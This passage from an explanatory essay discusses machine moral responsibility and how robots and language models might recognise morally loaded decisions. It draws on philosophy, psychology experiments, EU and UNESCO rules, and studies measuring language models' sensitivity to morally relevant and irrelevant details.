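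Suppose also that stopping raises a hospital patient's risk of death from 5 to 15 per cent. If the robot stops and a patient dies because of the delay, the robot is responsible for that death, to a degree of at least 0.1. It may therefore be responsible for a death whichever option it takes, so the definition can't determine which option was right, as Beckers intends. Blame and praise require further judgements about how good or bad the outcome was, what the alternative would have been and what the agent would have sacrificed by choosing it. The definition also leaves out responsibility without causation, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship.

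The most important omission from Beckers's definition is moral understanding. A planner that had a table of probabilities but no understanding of why death matters could meet all three conditions. The definition could help such a planner avoid causing foreseeable harm, but meeting it would not make the planner a fair target for blame.

### Companies as responsible agents

Companies show that a responsible agent need not be a single human being, at least according to Christian List and Philip Pettit, who defended this view in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They argue that a group can hold views that don't simply match those of most of its members. Suppose a committee will send the medicine robot only if the medicine is urgent and the road is safe enough:

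| | Is the medicine urgent? | Is the road safe enough? | Send the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most members think the medicine is urgent and most think the road is safe enough, but most are against sending the robot. If the committee followed the majority on every question, it would contradict itself. It could avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and then sending the robot, although two of its three members oppose that. List and Pettit think an organisation that manages its views this way can be an agent in its own right.

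They also argue that blaming individuals isn't always enough. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but a prosecution for manslaughter failed. If only individuals could be responsible, people could organise a company so that nobody answered for the harm it did. Sparrow has a similar worry about weapons.

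List has since extended the argument to AI. According to Gogoshin, List requires a responsible agent to make moral judgements about its choices and respond to those judgements, to have access to the relevant information, and to control what it does. A company can meet the first requirement through its compliance department or ethics committee. List sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't meet all three, and considers it an empirical question whether a particular machine does.

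Comparing machines to companies answers some objections to machine responsibility. A company has no brain, and its founders chose its purpose, but people don't usually think either fact excuses it. However, a compliance department consists of people who understand why bribery is wrong, and a machine would need something else to do their job. A fine costs a company's shareholders money and gives its directors a reason to change how it operates, but a robot usually owns nothing, so its owner would pay the fine. A law could require every robot to have an insurance fund, which would compensate victims but wouldn't make the robot blameworthy.

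Holding a company responsible doesn't excuse the directors who caused the harm. Similarly, if people ever held robots responsible, they could still blame the engineers and officers behind them.

### Whom people blame

Experiments show that many people are willing to blame robots. In 2012 the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. At the end, Robovie misjudged the student's performance in a game and denied them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent of the students attributed some moral accountability to Robovie. On average, they held it less accountable than they would a person but more accountable than a vending machine.

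Bertram Malle, Scheutz and colleagues compared blame for robots and humans in two online experiments in 2015, with 316 participants in total. In their story, either a repairman or a repair robot could divert a runaway train in a mine, killing one miner but saving four. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing.

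In a later set of surveys, published in 2019, Malle and colleagues asked people about a human pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone deciding whether to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. Among those asked about the AI system, 72 per cent were comfortable making moral judgements about it, compared with only 51 per cent among those asked about the drone. Participants who did judge the machines mostly thought the machines should make the same decision as the pilot. But participants blamed the pilot and the machines differently, apparently in part because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify his decision.

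These results matter for deciding how to introduce robots or explain their mistakes, but they don't show that robots deserve blame, because people can blame someone on the basis of a false belief. Many of Kahn's students thought Robovie had thoughts and feelings. If it had none, their blame may have been misplaced. Asking people in a questionnaire how much blame a robot deserves also encourages them to treat it as a possible target, and a participant who gives it a high score may mean only that it malfunctioned badly. The difference between the AI system and the drone suggests that the way a machine is described can change people's willingness to judge it morally, even when it faces the same decision.

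## What makes a decision a moral one

Even if nobody can blame the medicine robot for anything, its makers need to know which of its decisions are moral ones. Some decisions are easy to classify, such as passing a pothole (routine) or stopping for the Marine (moral), but most are harder. For example, a self-driving car on a street with parked cars on both sides can drive at 50 km/h or at 30. Both speeds are legal and the street looks empty, so the choice seems routine.

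Suppose a child runs out 15 metres ahead of a self-driving car, which takes half a second to react and then slows by 8 metres per second every second. From 30 km/h, the car stops in about 8.5 metres. From 50 km/h, it would need 19 metres, so it hits the child at about 29 km/h. On a street 500 metres long, driving at the lower speed adds 24 seconds to the passenger's trip. Whoever set the speed made a trade-off between the passenger's time and the risk to the child, perhaps without noticing.

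Following distance involves a similar trade-off. At 108 km/h, a lane can carry about 3,100 cars an hour if they keep one second apart, but only about 1,700 at two seconds apart. The shorter gap gets more people home on time but leaves each car less room to brake.

### Whether every decision is moral

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *From Automation to Autonomy and the Ubiquity of Moral Decision Making* (2018) that all decisions are, in an important sense, moral decisions. He gives two reasons why people overlook this. With automated systems, designers and users divide the work between them, so each can easily leave questions of value to the other. With autonomous systems, people concentrate on dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill one person or another.

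London also distinguishes several roles moral values can play in a decision. They can be filters, which remove options; utilities, which add to or subtract from an option's score; or defaults, which hold unless there is a reason to depart from them. In a self-driving car, a filter might rule out any speed at which the car could not stop within the distance it can see. A utility might weigh minutes saved against the risk of injury. A default might be to stay two seconds behind the next car, except briefly when someone merges in front.

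Filters make London's claim plausible even for the pothole. The robot could avoid the pothole by swerving into a cyclist, but a moral value rules out that option before the robot chooses between left and right. If every decision is moral in this sense, however, the word "moral" no longer distinguishes the pothole case from the Marine case, and an engineer still has to find out which decisions need more care.

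Whereas London points to values already at work in ordinary settings, Scheutz, who described the medicine robot, argues that any ordinary situation can quickly turn into a morally charged one, in which whatever the robot does may harm someone. The pothole decision was routine because both sides of the road were clear. If a child were sitting on the left and a drunk man were lying on the right, the same pothole would present a moral problem. If Scheutz is right, nobody can write a complete list of moral situations in advance.

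A routine decision can turn into a moral one, but this is much more likely for some machines than for others. In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, Bendel observes that robots exploring volcano craters or Mars rarely face moral conflicts, whereas such conflicts become common once machines spread through society.

### Relevance, judgement and dilemma

People also use "moral decision" to mean three different things. A decision has *moral relevance* if moral considerations bear on it at all. It needs *fresh moral judgement* if no existing rule or habit settles it acceptably, so someone has to weigh the considerations in that case. It is a *moral dilemma* if every option means doing a serious wrong or giving up something the decision-maker ought to protect.

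| Decision | Moral relevance | Fresh moral judgement | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a pothole on an empty road | Hardly any | No | No |
| Braking for a child, with nobody behind | Yes | No | No |
| Driving past a man on the pavement who may be ill or asleep | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leaving the Marine when a patient will die without the medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Braking for the child is a matter of life and death, but nobody needs to think about it at the time, because every decent designer settled it long before. Stopping to check on the man on the pavement, by contrast, takes little effort, so it poses no dilemma, but no simple rule separates someone who needs help from someone who wants to be left alone.

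A developer who thinks only dilemmas are moral decisions will test a car on trolley problems and leave its speed and following distance to the engineers' habits. Trolley problems may also be poor tests. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers misapply these thought experiments when they use them to validate a car's decision-making, because they misunderstand what dilemmas are for. Philosophers compare pairs of trolley cases to find out why people judge them differently. The cases have no agreed answers that could be used to grade a machine.

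### Welfare, rights and conflicting values

An obvious test is whether a decision affects other people's welfare or rights. Welfare alone is too narrow, since a drone that secretly films a woman in her garden may never cause her harm she notices. With rights included, the test covers most of the clear cases, but it also covers nearly every other decision, because every route a delivery van could take brings noise and fumes to somebody's street. It is therefore a reasonable test of moral relevance but a poor guide to which decisions need fresh judgement.

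Another test is whether values conflict. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. A surgical robot partway through a brain operation might have to choose between continuing, which risks damaging the patient's brain, and stopping, which would greatly shorten the patient's life expectancy. A surveillance drone compromises a stranger's privacy if it profiles him, but may compromise other people's safety if it doesn't. Conflicts like these are a good sign that someone needs to think about the decision, because a simple rule that protects one value will sometimes sacrifice the other.

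A decision can be morally serious without any real conflict of values. If a nurse orders a care robot to slap a patient, the order is the only reason to do it. Values can also conflict in a decision that isn't moral, as when a robot vacuum can clean either quickly or quietly in an empty house next to a deaf neighbour. Testing for a conflict of values works only if those values are moral ones, and the test doesn't show which values are moral.

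### Moral and conventional rules

A method from psychology might help distinguish moral decisions from routine ones. In the 1970s Elliot Turiel began studying how children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the method. An experimenter tells a child about someone who breaks a rule, for example by pushing a classmate off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school. The experimenter then asks whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher allowed it or if it happened in another school or country, and why.

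Turiel classes a child's judgement as moral if the child thinks the act is wrong even if the authorities permit it, and wrong elsewhere too. He expects the child to explain such a judgement by harm, injustice or someone's rights. He classes the judgement as conventional if the child thinks the act is wrong only where a rule forbids it. Most children answered the two sorts of question differently by age four, which surprised psychologists who had thought small children regard all rules as commands from adults.

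A version of this test would suit a robot in a hospital corridor. It might have one rule to keep right and another not to run into patients. The robot should obey if the hospital's director tells it to keep left from now on, but refuse if she tells it to stop avoiding patients.

Traffic rules are a problem for the test, though. Driving on the right is a pure convention, but a car that breaks it may kill someone. Speed limits are partly conventional and partly moral. A council could change a limit from 50 to 40, but it couldn't make driving past a school gate at 100 acceptable while children were leaving. So even if the test classifies rules correctly, it may not classify decisions correctly, because breaking a conventional rule can be as serious as breaking a moral one.

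Critics also doubt that it sorts rules correctly. In 1987 Richard Shweder and colleagues compared orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar with Americans in Chicago. Both groups thought it was morally wrong to kick a sleeping dog. But the Indians also thought it was a serious moral wrong for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, which the Americans didn't consider wrong at all. Turiel and colleagues replied that the Indians saw a harm that the Americans didn't, because the Indians believed the son's meal would prevent his father's soul from receiving salvation.

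Jonathan Haidt and colleagues therefore asked participants directly whether anyone was hurt. In one story, a family ate its dog after a car had killed it. People in Recife, a poorer Brazilian city, were more likely to treat such acts as moral wrongs than people in Philadelphia, and social class made a bigger difference than location. However, Haidt's questions included one about punishment, which weakens the result because people punish breaches of convention too. Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues later used questions closer to Turiel's and asked about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Participants still judged many of the acts as they would moral wrongs, while describing them as harmless.

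Shaun Nichols suggested that strong feeling, rather than harm, explains the pattern. His participants thought it was wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his own water before drinking it, even if the hosts had said anyone could. But when Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether anyone was negatively affected, 71 per cent said the other guests were. Those participants were also more likely to think the hosts' permission made no difference. This supports Turiel's emphasis on harm but doesn't explain the evidence from other cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats how to explain that evidence as an open question.

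Some philosophers have stopped trying to separate moral judgements from other kinds. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, surveys work that has led many researchers to conclude that moral judgement is not a distinctive kind of judgement. Stich, in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, thinks that attempts to define it have failed. Even a perfect version of Turiel's test would show only which judgements people treat as moral, not whether those judgements are right.

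Harm is still a useful sign to the designer of a cleaning robot that a rule matters morally. People of several nationalities and religions judge familiar harms, such as one child hitting another, by the moral pattern. But when Daniel Kelly and colleagues and Daniel Fessler and colleagues, in separate studies, asked about graver acts such as whipping, slavery and rape, the answers departed sharply from that pattern, though other researchers dispute the methods. Harm is also not the only sign. A robot that wiped the toilet with a flag would hurt nobody, but many owners would think it had done something much worse than use the wrong cloth.

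### Stakes and moral intensity

Whether a decision is a moral one does not seem to depend on how high the stakes are. If a Mars rover drives into a hole, its owners may lose a fortune, but choosing its route is still mainly a technical problem. Most people would recognise a care robot's lie to a patient about whether her son telephoned as a moral matter, even though far less is at risk.

Thomas Jones, who studied ethics in business, offered a more detailed measure in 1991. He thought moral issues vary in *moral intensity*, which has six components:

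- *Magnitude of consequences* is the total harm or benefit to everyone affected.
- *Social consensus* is how far people agree that the act is good or bad.
- *Probability of effect* is how likely it is that the act will happen and have the expected consequences.
- *Temporal immediacy* is how soon the consequences will begin.
- *Proximity* is how close the decision-maker feels to the people affected, whether socially, culturally, psychologically or physically.
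- *Concentration of effect* is how few people share a given amount of harm or benefit. Denying ten people $10,000 each is more concentrated than denying 10,000 people $10 each.

Jones did not provide a scoring system, but a rough scale from 0 to 3 is enough to compare two robot decisions. One is whether to stop for the Marine, whom the robot has a 50 per cent chance of saving. The other is whether a manufacturer's cars should stay one second behind the car ahead instead of two. Suppose the shorter gap adds one death per 100 million trips. Someone who made 1,000 trips a year would cause one such death every 100,000 years on average, but a fleet that made two billion trips a year would cause about twenty every year.

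| Component | Stopping for the Marine | Shortening the fleet's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2: his life, and some risk to patients | 3: about twenty lives a year |
| Consensus | 3: almost everyone objects to abandoning him | 1: people disagree about how close is too close |
| Probability | 2: an even chance of saving him | 3: some deaths are almost certain |
| Immediacy | 3: he may die within the hour | 1: the deaths come over many years |
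| Proximity | 3: he serves in the same forces | 0: the victims are unknown strangers |
| Concentration | 3: most of the harm falls on one man | 0: millions of people share the risk |
| Total | 16 | 8 |

The Marine's case scores twice as high as the decision about following distance, although that decision will kill far more people, so the scores are hard to accept as a ranking of importance. But Jones mainly wanted to explain how people in organisations behave, and he predicted that they would recognise a moral issue more often when its intensity was high. If he was right, a company's engineers may never notice that following distance, with its lower score, is a moral question.

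Magnitude and probability plainly affect how much a decision matters. Immediacy matters much less, since a death in ten years is still a death. Proximity is disputed. A medic may owe more to her own unit than to strangers, but a car manufacturer has no similar reason to neglect other road users. Many people also think it is worse to impose one great loss on a single person than to spread small losses among thousands. The manufacturer can't use this to justify spreading a small risk of death among millions of people, because the result is a great loss for twenty of them.

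### A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds

Every measure of the stakes depends on whose interests count, and a designer can change that. Bendel (2017), in *LADYBIRD*, describes a robot vacuum cleaner that would spare beneficial insects. An ordinary one sucks up spiders and beetles along with the crumbs. Bendel proposed to control LADYBIRD by a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action:

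1. Is there anything in the robot's path? If not, the robot continues its routine cleaning.
2. Is it an animal? If not, other considerations apply, for example whether it might be jewellery or money that someone has dropped.
3. How large is it? The robot can't suck in a cat, so it has no need to switch off for one.
4. What kind of small animal is it? For a ladybird, the robot stops and, if necessary, informs the user.

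To answer the last question, the robot could look for a reddish or yellowish colour, then for spots, and then compare the whole shape with pictures of known species. It needs all three methods because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. Bendel would annotate the questions with the reasons for them, which can be moral, economic or related to safe operation, so that anyone who disagreed could see where. *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (Bendel, 2019) reports that three of his students built a small mobile robot in 2017 that recognised ladybirds or similar objects and paused when it found one.

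A designer can make vacuuming a moral matter by changing the robot's options, even though the ladybird's life is worth the same whichever robot is cleaning. An ordinary vacuum robot can't distinguish a ladybird from a crumb, so it can't spare the ladybird and still pick up the crumb. Once a robot has the sensors to tell them apart, something has to determine whether it spares the ladybird. A manufacturer that added the same sensors to protect dropped earrings would face this question too, even if nobody at the company had thought about insects.

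LADYBIRD's designer makes almost all of the moral judgements in advance. When the robot later finds a ladybird under the sofa, it applies a rule already set in its decision tree. It would need a new judgement if it found an animal that the tree didn't anticipate, or so many ladybirds that they became a plague, a case in which Bendel accepts that people may have to act against them.

Bendel draws the line elsewhere for cars. In his decision tree, a self-driving car checks the road for objects up to 40 metres ahead. It makes an emergency stop for a human and considers the size and rarity of other animals, but it ignores insects and molluscs because braking for them would be uneconomical and would largely defeat the purpose of driving. A ladybird therefore matters in the design of a vacuum cleaner but not of a car, which is consistent if the line depends on how impractical it is to spare the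 insect as well as on the insect's worth.

Bendel also argues that household machines don't need a universal ethics because the owner's morality is enough. A buyer who wants to get rid of spiders could order a version that sucks them up, although Bendel admits that this contradicts the purpose of an animal-friendly robot. He later discussed a menu that owners could use to adjust the machine's morality. That works as long as only the owner's feelings are at stake. If insects are moral patients, killing them is no more a private matter than the treatment of a dog, and a menu would only pass the decision to the owner.

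### Where law and policy draw the line

Lawmakers have had to decide which automated decisions need special rules without waiting for agreement about morality. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly" affects them. The article allows exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement as examples of significant decisions. A program's film recommendations would not normally meet the test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article but kept the test of legal or similarly significant effects.

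The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems for certain listed uses as high-risk, in sensitive areas such as employment, education, credit and migration. Their makers have to meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, unless it profiles people. One ground for exemption is that the system performs only a "narrow procedural task". The Act's preamble gives the examples of sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicates among applications. Other grounds cover systems that improve work a human has already finished, check past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepare material for someone else's assessment.

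These requirements do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before, and the Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the other group of high-risk systems, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they mainly bought time.

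UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, sets a much higher threshold in its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It advises that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and that a human should make the final decision when the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. The Recommendation has been in effect since its adoption but does not bind states as a treaty would.

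The three tests classify the same decisions differently:

| Decision | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vacuum robot sucks up a ladybird | Routine | Routine | Routine |
| A program sorts loan applications by document type | Routine | Routine, as a narrow procedural task | Routine |
| A program refuses someone a loan | Significant | High-risk | Routine, unless hard to reverse |
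| A car keeps one second behind the next car | Routine | Mostly left to vehicle safety law | Unclear |
| A military robot drives past an injured Marine | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | A human should decide |

None of these is a general test for moral decisions. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, so it doesn't cover the choice of following distance, which isn't about anyone in particular. The AI Act's exemption depends on the kind of task, but a small task can have large effects. If a program wrongly marks an asylum application as a duplicate and an official deletes it without looking, the applicant may lose their chance of asylum because of a clerical step. The Act's general condition about significant risk should keep such a system from being exempt, but only if its maker foresees the mistake, since the maker does the assessment.

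UNESCO's rule has the opposite problem. A car that brakes for a child makes a life-and-death decision, and almost everyone wants the car to make it because a human would react too slowly. The rule's wording, "as a rule", allows this exception without giving a reason for it.

### The line as a threshold

These laws pick out decisions that deserve a different procedure, such as human oversight or a chance to object, without defining what morality is. Van der Waa and colleagues similarly define a morally sensitive situation as one whose moral dimensions are important enough to warrant moral decision-making, which takes more work than regular decision-making. On this threshold view, most decisions can still be routine even if London is right that every decision has some moral relevance.

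What counts as important enough depends on what the extra work would achieve. Suppose that *p* is the probability that fresh moral judgement would lead to a better choice than the routine does, *L* is how much better that choice would be in moral terms, and *c* is the cost of the judgement, including any delay. Fresh judgement is then worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *c*

For the pothole, *L* is almost zero. When a child runs into the road, *L* is enormous, but *p* is tiny because braking is nearly always right, and *c* is enormous because any delay could kill the child. Emergency braking therefore belongs in the routine even though a life depends on it. For the Marine, *L* is large, *p* is considerable because the order to deliver medicine did not cover his case, and *c* is small because ten seconds of thought would do little harm. The formula also fits the ladybird, because stopping to consider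 it would barely hinder a vacuum cleaner but would make driving impossible.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and some philosophers would object to multiplying them at all. They would say that if the drone has no right to film people in their homes, no calculation is needed to rule it out. The threshold view can accommodate this, because a firm prohibition, like the rule about braking, settles the question in advance. The drone would need fresh judgement only where the prohibition might have an exception, for instance if it detected smoke coming from a bedroom window.

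A more serious objection is that the view is circular, because deciding that a matter is too trivial for moral judgement is itself a moral judgement. Someone who doesn't care about insects, or about the people on a noisy street, will set *L* too low. This is true, but people can make that judgement once instead of at every pothole. They can take time to consult those affected, and revise the judgement when complaints or accidents show they were wrong. How a machine could recognise the exceptions, and who should then decide, are separate problems.

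The threshold also has to apply to the setting for a whole fleet of cars rather than to each trip. When one car follows another by one second on a single trip, the risk of death is one in 100 million, which is too small to justify interrupting the journey to deliberate. Across the fleet, however, that following distance kills twenty people a year. The manufacturer chooses the setting once for all its cars, and those deaths would justify spending a few weeks debating the choice.

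## How a machine can recognise a morally loaded decision

A manufacturer can set a self-driving car's following distance in advance, but the car itself has to notice when something comes up that its rules didn't anticipate. People often fail at this too. As a test, the psychologist Robert Sternberg told 17 students in a leadership seminar that he had felt underpaid for a consulting trip and had made up for it by claiming his expenses twice, once from his hosts and once from his university. Nobody objected. When he asked whether anything was wrong, quite a few were embarrassed. Others had assumed that he was joking or that a teacher must have a good reason, and some thought he was entitled to the money if he could get away with it.

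In an article for teachers, ASCD's *Ethics* (2011), Sternberg divides the path from an event to ethical action into eight steps. The first three concern recognition:

1. Notice that something has happened that may call for a response.
2. See that it has a moral dimension.
3. Decide that the moral dimension is significant.

The person then has to take responsibility, find a moral rule, work out what it requires, prepare for the consequences and act. A student who heard only an anecdote failed at the first step. One who heard a clever way to get fair pay failed at the second, and one who thought the claim was dubious but too minor to matter failed at the third.

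The medicine robot could fail at the first step by mistaking the Marine for a sandbag, at the second by merely steering around him, and at the third by giving his injury too little weight to interrupt a delivery. If the robot gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73 per cent of the time.

The steps overlap, though, because what a machine detects depends on what its makers built it to look for. An ordinary vacuum robot fails to detect a ladybird because its makers had no interest in insects. Designers therefore settle part of the second step when they choose the sensors and labels for the first.

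### Three ways to build a detector

The simplest detector of morally loaded decisions is a fixed list of triggers, such as a person lying down, a child within ten metres, or an order that contains the word "hurt". The list is fast to check, and anyone can read it and object to it. Rules like these suit dangers that people can describe in advance. For example, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's model for directing robots halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear.

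A machine that uses a fixed list to recognise moral decisions will miss whatever the list leaves out. In a case that Kilov and colleagues wrote for language models, a girl in a shop puts a pack of gum in her pocket, and her mother pays for the other groceries. The word "steal" doesn't appear in the story, so a machine checking for moral words would miss the theft, but it might flag a sentence about a driver who "kills" the engine.

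Engineers can now make such lists much longer. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) cites roboticists who said in 2009 that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English. Language models can apply rules written in English. The paper proposes using AI models to generate undesirable situations, write rules against them and summarise the rules into a "constitution" for robots. The result is more concrete than Asimov's laws, but it may still not cover a situation unlike any the models generated.

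A second option is a trained classifier. People label thousands of situations as morally loaded or routine, and the program learns to predict the label. It can flag situations that nobody listed, but it also reproduces the labellers' blind spots. If they labelled decisions about following distance as routine, the classifier will too. Kilov and colleagues make a similar point about Delphi, a system that predicts people's moral judgements. They argue that a program that perfectly predicted people's arithmetic answers would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. They also cite an experiment by Albrecht and colleagues, who reversed language models' moral verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content.

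A classifier that keeps learning from its operators may also get worse as they do. *Teaching for Ethical Reasoning* (Sternberg, 2012) describes "ethical drift", in which the standards of a person or organisation decline so gradually that nobody notices. If operators slowly came to accept leaving casualties behind, a classifier trained on their recent decisions would learn to treat this as routine.

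The third option is to give a language model a description or images of the scene and ask it to list the morally relevant features. Nobody has to anticipate the pack of gum or label thousands of examples, and the operator gets a list to check. But a model asked for moral features will usually find some, even in a pothole, so the list doesn't show whether the decision deserves fresh judgement. The request also prompts the model to look for moral features, as Sternberg's question prompted his class, so the model doesn't have to notice unprompted that there might be any. Engineers can have the robot ask the model at every decision, though this takes time. The list may still omit an important feature or change because of an irrelevant detail.

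### When the relevant features are buried

Kilov and colleagues tested whether language models leave out what matters morally. In each of two experiments, they gave six models 12 short cases. For each case, they asked each model to name up to five morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, give reasons, recommend an action and list further information that might be relevant. Members of the public did the same tasks. Others, 590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second, then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one for each task.

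The first experiment used cases from earlier research, in which the moral problem is easy to find. In one, a technology reviewer finds that a product is potentially harmful and must choose between criticising it publicly and staying silent to please the company. For the second experiment, the researchers prepared new cases, removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant ones. In one of these, the reader has to notice that three children may need help. A volunteer for a cat rescue visits their home to see whether it is suitable for a cat. There has been rain, a train goes by, and boxes cover the floor. The children are thin, wear clothes with holes in them and try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw.

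The researchers analysed the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength. If one competitor's strength exceeds another's by *β*, its chance of winning a comparison is 1/(1 + *e*^−*β*). Converting the published values of *β* in this way gives each model's chance of beating the lay person's answer at identifying relevant features:

| | Cases from earlier research | New cases with buried features |
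|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Professional philosophers | Did not take part | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task. In the second, three models did significantly worse at identifying features, and two of these, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighing them. No model differed significantly from the lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, so the models were weak mainly at identifying the features that mattered. The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any task, although the judges were also lay people and might not have valued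 what philosophers do well.

Kilov and colleagues call the result a striking reversal. Claude's chance of winning clearly fell, but only modestly, from slightly above half to about two in five. The human competition was also strong, because the researchers picked the best of several lay answers to each case. Clutter may not explain the whole drop, since the models may have seen the older cases in training and lost that advantage on the new ones. The models in the study are now old, but the cat-rescue case is still a good example of what a detector has to handle.

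### When irrelevant details change the verdict

A detector can also fail by responding to morally irrelevant details. Some psychological experiments suggest that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in language models. They collected 60 "moral distractors", half short stories and half images, that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but had no bearing on the moral question. A story might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They put one before each moral case and measured how much the model's probabilities changed.

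In ambiguous cases, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide, the stories changed the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The models were also unstable in clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. With unpleasant stories, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, was on average about 30 points less likely to choose the right action than with no story. However, the difference between unpleasant and neutral stories was at most 9 points for any model, so much of this drop must have come simply from adding text.

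The unpleasantness itself mattered more when the models judged other people's everyday behaviour. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, was 48 points more likely to call the behaviour wrong after an unpleasant story than with no story, and 53 points more likely than after a neutral one. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and made some worse.

Qwen3 4B's written reasoning suggests a partial explanation. It included the possibility that an earlier unpleasant experience might have put the person in a bad mood. Mood is relevant when predicting what someone will do, but not when deciding what they should do, and a model that has learned to continue human stories may confuse the two. Most of the models in this study were small, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1, the only large one, so the results may not apply to today's leading models.

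### Measuring stability with MORPH-1K

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, by Kilov and several of the same colleagues, reached its more optimistic assessment with a larger test and newer models. The test, MORPH-1K, contains 1,000 cases about personal, professional and wider social life. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case. They repeated this after the researchers added one of Shaw and colleagues' stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. The added material shouldn't change what matters morally, so a sensitive model should list much the same features both times.

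To compare the lists without a human judge, the researchers used a program that turns a text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows:

cos *θ* = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** · **b** is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |**a**| and |**b**| are the lengths of the arrows. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns injury and one for how much it concerns dishonesty. Two texts with embeddings (4, 3) and (3, 4) would have a similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Texts with embeddings (4, 3) and (8, 6) would have a similarity of 1 because the arrows point in the same direction and their lengths don't affect the similarity. The individual numbers in real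 embeddings seldom have such simple meanings.

The researchers matched each feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other and averaged the similarity scores. They did this in both directions, since the lists could differ in length. Any two lists of moral features have something in common, so the researchers also compared each model's answers across 500 pairs of unrelated cases and used the average similarity as a floor. The floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. The models' mean scores for clean and noisy versions of the same case ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, and every model was well above its own floor. The added material often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. The method can detect failures, since a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored near or below the floor in several conditions.

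This need not contradict Shaw and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things in different models. A model could list the same features after reading about a foul smell and still reach a harsher verdict. The MORPH-1K result would matter more to an operator who used a model only to spot morally relevant features.

Stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient. If a model's list changes because of the weather, the model is responding to something it should ignore. But a model can also be wrong in the same way every time. One that always leaves out neglected children would do so whether or not a train went by. The paper gives the extreme example of a model that produces the same generic answer to every case. The floor helps detect such a model, because its answers to unrelated cases would also match, making its floor as high as its score. The floor doesn't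 help detect a model that gives varied answers but consistently misses the same moral issue.

An average can also hide the loss of one important feature. Suppose a model lists five features of the Marine's case, and in the noisy version it keeps four of them, with a similarity of 0.95 each, but leaves out his injury, which is the reason the robot might stop. If the closest remaining match for the injury scores 0.60, the average in that direction is (4 × 0.95 + 0.60)/5, or 0.88, which is still higher than any model's mean score.

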